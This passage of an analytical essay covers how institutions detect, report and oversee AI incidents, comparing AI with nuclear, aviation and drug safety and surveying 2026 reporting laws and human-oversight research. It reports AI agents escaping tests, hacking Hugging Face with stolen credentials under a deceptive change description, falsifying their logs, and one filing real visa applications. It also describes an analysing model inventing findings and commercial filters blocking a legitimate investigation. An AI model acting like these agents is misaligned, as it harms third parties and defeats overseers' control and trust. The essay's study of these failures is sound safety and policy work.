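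OpenAI's new alarm rules address this second problem. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. Staff now have to show that it is safe to continue, whereas before they had to decide that an alert was serious enough to justify stopping. An hour for both steps would fit easily into a warning of more than a day, provided false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep following the rule.

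Any such monitor is less reliable if the system it watches can influence the records it reads.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model used for monitoring sorted the company's security data, and that connections between several signals revealed an intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job the company says would normally take days.

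Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected obstacle when it first tried to use leading commercial models for the investigation. Their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advised others to have one ready before an emergency.

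Wijk and colleagues had a more serious problem when they investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only some of them and had to rely substantially on the model's judgment. One of the analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice some of these errors and expect that others remain.

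The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysing agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which both checks had the same weakness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar pattern in research on self-correction, which works less well when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it reviews.

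Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but say they might not have detected it. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Where possible, they compared the results with evidence the model had not produced. For example, they used 20 exact times from OpenAI's records to test their method for working out when the agents had acted. These checks are a better reason to trust the findings than a second opinion from the same model.

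### What makes trust reasonable

Trust in automatic correction is justified, unlike the faith of Forster's characters, if four conditions hold. Engineers can check each of them at least partly.

A safeguard should not share the weaknesses of the system it protects. Engineers can plant faults to test whether two monitors fail independently. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults, about 10 should escape both by chance. If 26 do, the monitors tend to miss the same faults, and a different kind of check would help more than a third similar monitor.

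Tests of a safeguard have to reproduce the conditions it will meet in use, including failures of its own parts. AWS responded to its outage by building tests for the recovery process that had collapsed.

Users need to know where a safeguard stops working. The Ariane inquiry called for every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. For an AI monitor, this would mean stating which kinds of behaviour its developers have tested it on.

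When a safeguard fails, the whole system should end up in a safe state. Shutting down one of Ariane 5's inertial reference units was safe only while the other was working, because the rocket couldn't pause in flight.

An emerging risk makes the first three conditions hard to meet, because nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of or state limits they haven't discovered. A safe state depends less on foresight. For example, a reactor's control rods fall when the power holding them is lost, whatever the reason. Developers could similarly design tests of AI agents to continue only while the monitor keeps confirming that the monitor itself is working. That would protect against a monitor that stops, but not against one that keeps running and misses the danger.

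## How do institutions handle known hazards, and what changes when the hazard is new?

Every safety test depends on a list of dangers that somebody has already thought of. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have built their lists over decades, mostly from accidents, and their regulators have turned them into routine checks. The three fields use different methods, but each has missed dangers that were not on its list.

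### Nuclear power: a list of accidents

Before a nuclear plant opens, its designers must show that it can withstand a fixed set of design-basis accidents. One is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The designers calculate what would happen if the pipe broke and one piece of safety equipment also failed. Under US rules, the calculation must show that the metal tubes around the fuel would get no hotter than 2,200°F.

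Designers also use defence in depth, a series of layers that each limit the harm if the earlier ones fail. In a nuclear reactor, the fuel tubes hold in the radioactive material, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick concrete building surrounds the vessel. Local authorities have evacuation plans in case all three fail. At Three Mile Island the outer layers kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

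Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely such accidents are. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first large assessment for US regulators, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The method uses event trees, which start with one fault and branch at each safeguard.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its emergency generators fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core, but it fails 1 time in 20. If the pump also fails, outside power must return in time to save the core, and in 1 case in 5 it doesn't.

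| Generators | Steam pump | Outside power returns in time | Result | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 0.0495 |
| Fail | Works | Not needed | Core safe | 0.000475 |
| Fail | Fails | Yes | Core safe | 0.00002 |
| Fail | Fails | No | Core damaged | 0.000005 |

The last figure is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or once in 200,000 years. A real assessment adds up thousands of such paths. Comparing the paths is often more useful than the total because it shows engineers where an improvement would help most. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and a mistake by operators.

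After that accident, the companies that ran US reactors formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and gives the results privately to the company's chief executive. The companies had a strong motive to cooperate, since another accident anywhere would hurt them all. But peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Regulators shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

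*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. The leading companies would jointly own an insurer that enforced standards and had members review one another's incidents. Peach Bottom suggests that this would work better if a regulator backed it.

### Comparing the estimates with the record

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. The usual count is five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The count is higher if it includes some early accidents, such as the one at the Fermi reactor.

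If the estimate were right and each meltdown were independent, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4 percent. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count three accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. The team had also studied American designs, not Soviet ones. US reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22 percent. Reactors worldwide appear to have been less safe than estimated, but there have been too few accidents to show whether the American figure was accurate or several times too low.

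A more serious problem is that the tree can leave out paths to an accident. In the example above, suppose the generators, the pump's controls and the connection to outside power are all in a basement, and a flood high enough to destroy all three comes once in 1,000 years. Such floods would add 0.001 core-damage accidents a year, 200 times the original estimate, and putting more generators in the same basement would not lower that number. The original calculation was correct for the paths it included, but a path that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the estimate. The stated margin of error doesn't cover such a path either, because it reflects only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree.

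The Reactor Safety Study nearly made this mistake, as its 1974 draft paid little attention to fires. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned the cables of many safety systems. The study's final version added an analysis of that fire. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's methods were sound but that it had greatly understated its uncertainty.

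### Aviation: learning from close calls

Aircraft designers sort possible failures by how bad the result would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for this, because a hundred aircraft flying without a break would need more than 1,100 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, and must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic. As the 737 MAX showed, the result depends on putting each failure in the right category first.

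After an accident, investigators look for causes and leave others to assign blame. In the United States, they work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been fully separate from the aviation regulator since 1975 and can therefore criticise it. The board can recommend changes but can't order them.

Accidents are now too rare for the aviation industry to learn everything it needs from them, so it also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

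The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event within ten days and the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

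These reports show how things go wrong but not how often, because people choose what to report. They work best when the reporter recognises that something dangerous almost happened.

### Medicines: small trials, then millions of patients

Drug regulators face a problem closer to the one AI poses, because they often approve products that nobody fully understands. They rely on tests of what a drug does. In the United States, companies usually test a drug on animals first, then on 20 to 100 people to check its safety. They then test it on a few hundred patients and finally on as many as 3,000, comparing it with a placebo or another treatment. A bad result at any stage can end the process while few people have been exposed.

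Even the largest trial can miss a rare side effect. If a side effect harms a share p of patients, the chance that a trial of n people includes no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

highest plausible rate after no cases ≈ 3 / n

A side effect that doesn't appear in a trial of 3,000 people could still affect 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, the side effect could harm 1,000 of them. This is why manufacturers must keep collecting reports after approval and tell the US regulator about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days.

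Such reports reveal unusual illnesses better than common ones. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and increased the risk of heart attacks. Many patients would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial published in 2000 found several times more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but its maker, Merck, argued that the other drug was protecting patients' hearts. Tens of millions of people had taken Vioxx by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a trial against a placebo found roughly double the risk.

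### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

Systems for handling known hazards depend on events that repeat, agreed ways to measure them, operators who must report them, regulators who can interpret the reports, and someone with authority to stop the activity. For AI agents, some of these conditions hold better than others.

Events do repeat, since several companies' agents broke out of tests in similar ways within a few months. But developers replace their models so often that a fault found in one may have disappeared from its successor or taken a different form. An airliner may stay in service for 30 years, so a fault found in one aircraft helps protect the rest.

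Exposure to risk is harder to measure for AI agents. Nuclear engineers count reactor-years and aviation safety experts count flight hours, but there is no equivalent unit for agents, whose runs may last seconds or days. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, wrote that by July 2025 there was no consensus even on what an AI incident was. They include both events that caused harm and events that could have. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting will be unreliable until standards exist. Work on standards has started, and more than 400 people attended a meeting in May on managing AI incidents, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST still lists evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work.

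A nuclear plant also has a licensed operator whom the law can require to report. Some AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer may never learn what they did. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They think laws should consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. New York's and California's laws instead cover models based on the resources used to train them.

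Regulators approve some medicines without fully understanding how they work, so they may not need to understand how a model works inside either. But a model, unlike a patient's liver, may behave differently because it is being tested. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by trial and error have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ people capable of testing these models, although the institute's own AI agents also escaped their limits.

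Authority to stop AI agents is the weakest of these conditions in the United States. Regulators can close a reactor, ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine. In 2024, California lawmakers passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required AI companies to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict a powerful model or withdraw it from the EU market. It is less clear how much this power helps with a model still in testing, where the most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

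### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. People need stronger evidence to justify stopping a technology when stopping it is more expensive, and on Collingridge's account the expense grows while they are still gathering that evidence.

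He didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be mistakes, even if they seemed slightly worse at first.

Often the harm was better understood than the dilemma implies. The European Environment Agency collected histories of such cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The volumes include similar histories of X-rays, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In many of these cases, officials had enough evidence to act long before they did, and more research won't fix that kind of failure.

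These cases are a biased sample, because the editors chose warnings that turned out to be right. The second volume tries to answer this objection with a study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four were real cases of unnecessary regulation. One was the US vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The study is useful evidence against the idea that regulators constantly overreact, but a list of known false alarms leaves out products that nobody developed because of the rules, and the benefits of those products are very hard to count.

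### The costs of precaution

Nuclear power is the most disputed example of such a loss. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. At those rates, a country that generates 100 terawatt-hours a year from coal instead of nuclear power has about 2,500 more deaths a year, mainly from air pollution. If safety rules kept reactors from replacing coal plants, they may have caused far more deaths than they prevented.

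In 1990, the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a US nuclear plant, even after allowing for inflation. Others blame economic conditions. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected after 1973, interest rates rose, and US companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the Three Mile Island accident. A 2020 study led by researchers at MIT found that safety rules explained part of the rise in costs, but that problems such as falling productivity on building sites were also major causes.

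Regulation probably made nuclear power scarcer, though nobody knows by how much. Critics can't assume that reactors would have been as safe without the rules. The clearest cases of harm from restricting nuclear power involve plants that already existed. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and two other economists estimated in 2019 that people cut back on heating as a result, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths by 2014, more than the accident's radiation is thought to have caused.

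Some precautions are far more burdensome than others. Closing an industry sacrifices everything it would have produced, while requiring companies to report what went wrong takes some staff time and may embarrass them. Reports also help people decide later whether a more burdensome precaution is justified.

### Why the OpenAI breakout was not reportable in California

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

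- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

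OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the last kind could apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had examined the same definition in July. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The hardest part of the definition to satisfy was the increase in catastrophic risk. In late August, after Snow's statement, outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This strengthened the case for deception but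 left open whether catastrophic risk had increased.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law makes a company determine whether a model was being deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, before the company knows whether it must report. The answers often become clear only after an investigation, and the purpose of reporting is to help find them.

A company has 15 days from discovering an incident to file a brief report, which gives the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it doesn't push companies to discover incidents sooner.

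The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's breakouts triggered the law, and that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that law and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, which might have found the earlier warning signs.

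### What European law required

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

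Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident, of which OpenAI notified the AI Office, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Even an alarming breakout could fall outside the Act's definition of a reportable incident if it caused no serious harm.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US federal guidance of October 2026 |
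|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Main trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception | Serious harm, disruption or breach of rights | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls |
| Harm needed | Usually | Yes | No |
| Covers near misses | No | No | Yes |

### Proposals to widen the rules

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara set out seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from a research organisation that studies AI policy. Governments should:

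- require companies to report near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to that agent;
- specify which data developers must keep;
- try out legal protections that encourage early and candid reports;
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

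OpenAI's timeline suggests what near-miss reporting could have achieved. On about 5 July, the company found that agents had taken over an internal service. With California's 15-day limit, a report would have been due around 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. But by about 26 May, staff had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A report on that would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. It could have helped only if an official had recognised its importance, which the company's own staff had not.

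The federal government moved in the same direction in October. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

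This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than California's does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies it to an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. SB 53 would almost certainly not have applied, because nobody had attacked the model or told it to do this and no one was hurt, but the case looks very much like a control incident.

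The definition still leaves room for judgment over which actions are "significant", and it excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. More importantly, the practices are voluntary. In October, a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

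Even a good report needs someone to investigate it. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and responded. An aircraft manufacturer can't set such terms for a crash investigation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, along with mandatory and voluntary reporting. In September 2026 experts again called for a federal investigator, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

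A bill introduced in Congress that November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers from both parties support it and are also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but it could not compel companies to provide evidence, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. To resemble the board that investigates air crashes, a new board would need the power to compel evidence and some protection from dismissal.

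### Does candid reporting need legal protection?

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. After OpenAI published its account, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Other companies may decide to write less down. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes "safe harbors", rules that protect companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, combined with penalties for false reports.

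The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, raised related concerns in slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argued that companies should be able to exchange information about dangers without accidentally triggering a duty to report, and it warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief first notice followed by a full report, which would largely resolve the concern about deadlines.

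The case against protecting companies from liability is that liability gives them a reason to prevent incidents. Hugging Face did nothing to cause the attack on its servers, and a company in its position should be able to recover its losses. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected having the government shield AI companies from liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing liability to enforce AI safety. Yet *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Emergent) reports that the administration's task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. These positions are compatible if companies get relief from regulators' penalties but their victims can still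 sue them.

Evidence from older industries supports both sides. Pilots reported more freely once NASA collected the reports, which supports giving people who report some protection. But that scheme mainly protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and it excludes accidents and crimes. A company that saved money on security is in a different position from a pilot who misheard an instruction. Drug makers must report serious side effects even though patients can sue them. After Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, companies kept filing reports because the law required it.

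Protection therefore seems most justified for AI companies that report near misses, which have no victims and which outsiders would rarely discover, and for employees who report them. When an AI agent has harmed someone outside the company, a legal duty to report is better than a promise of immunity. AI law could also copy a compromise from US aviation law, which bars crash investigators' conclusions from lawsuits for damages but generally allows the facts they gather.

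## Which measures keep human intervention possible?

Incident reports help people prevent future accidents, but people also need to be able to stop an accident that is already happening. The European Union has tried to guarantee this through Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

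### What the law requires

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* puts most of the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces;
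- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that recognise people from a distance, for example by their faces, a stricter rule requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this rule for police, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

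Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, including knowledge of the system and the power to act. But it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or specify how much time that person should have. It is aimed at risks from a system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so protection against an emerging risk depends mainly on overseers noticing something odd. The article applies to systems in use, so it does little about tests inside AI companies.

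Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed it. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. Under the regulation, companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support them in learning about it.

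Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning older systems, even if a new design would be easier to oversee.

### Does a legal duty help?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. Green argues that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. Agencies adopt faulty algorithms because a person will be checking them, and both the agencies and their suppliers can avoid blame when something goes wrong. Even so, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that a human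 in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which describes 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. One is that overseers have the means to override a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Another assumption is that overseers want to reduce the risk. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically accused welfare recipients of owing money, many employees processed the debt notices without proper review because their targets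 rewarded volume.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after democratic review and approval.

Another option is to keep the legal duty but place it on whoever designs the overseer's job. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, agrees that current laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do anything. That person may then be blamed when the system fails. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. The company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

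Htin would use negligence law to pressure companies. US courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Somebody is negligent if they skipped a precaution whose burden was smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The same comparison determines whether a precautionary stop is worthwhile.

Suppose a hospital could remove a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss by spending $50,000 a year on training doctors to recognise its diagnostic program's mistakes. The expected saving is $100,000 a year, so a court could find the hospital negligent for skipping the training. Htin would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

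This is a good reply to Green's concern about blame, because a company could no longer protect itself by appointing an unprepared overseer. It works less well for emerging risks, since nobody can estimate the probability of a danger that has never occurred. It also depends on good standards, and Europe postponed its rules partly because the standards weren't ready. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that courts and regulators will struggle to enforce a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause it. Requiring companies to measure how many mistakes their overseers catch, as Green's proposal implies, would be easier to enforce.

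### Helping the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help people who supervise AI agents. They test none of them in their position paper, but researchers have tried some of the ideas in other settings.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Mackworth and later researchers found that breaks reduce the decline in attention |
| Regular practice without automation | People caught more failures after a spell of manual control in a 1996 flight simulation. Long-term effects on skill are less clear |
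| Recording one's own answer first | People relied less on wrong advice in a 2021 experiment |
| Planted errors | Airports have used them for years, but there is little evidence about AI agents |
| Rotation between tasks | EU airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. There is little evidence about AI agents |
| Tracking signs of careless approval | Mostly untested with AI agents |

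Deliberate pauses make people think before they see or accept the system's answer. In the 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI program that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the program's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately received a suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed some. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may remove the pauses.

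Experts can also benefit from making their own judgment before they see an automated suggestion. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI program. Although they could see the whole image in both cases, the most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong.

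Overseers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. The system's own explanation is a poor substitute for such information. In another experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

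Planted errors keep people alert and measure how alert they are. Airport software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, and people miss rare targets more often. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

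An organisation needs many planted errors to measure reviewers' performance accurately. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Planting errors in an agent's work is also riskier than adding a picture to an X-ray, because a missed error could end up in a working program unless something removes it automatically. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use such data to judge employees, who may then try to look careful. A reviewer who knows the company tracks reviewing time can leave the page open for longer.

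These measures mostly help people notice familiar kinds of mistakes. Regular practice may also help with emerging risks, because people who still do the work themselves are more likely to notice when a result makes no sense.

### When human review makes results worse

Even an attentive reviewer can do harm by overruling a system that was right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but modestly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, than the better of the two alone.

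Whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone depended on who was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who were better than the system at the task also seemed better at judging when to trust it.

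These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they involved much weaker systems than today's. Later results are mixed. In a 2024 study of 50 doctors diagnosing written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored around 90 percent. The EDPS describes a 2025 study in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair program's recommendations than a biased one's.

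In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI program sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists made the final decisions. Kristina Lång and her colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44 percent less reading work. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program's judgment.

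As AI systems improve, they will more often be better at the task than the people reviewing them. This is a strong argument against having people second-guess every decision, but a weaker one against oversight, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an AI system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects 60 of them but changes 140 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the total rises to 280. The review still reduces total harm if the corrected mistakes were, on average, more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the new ones.

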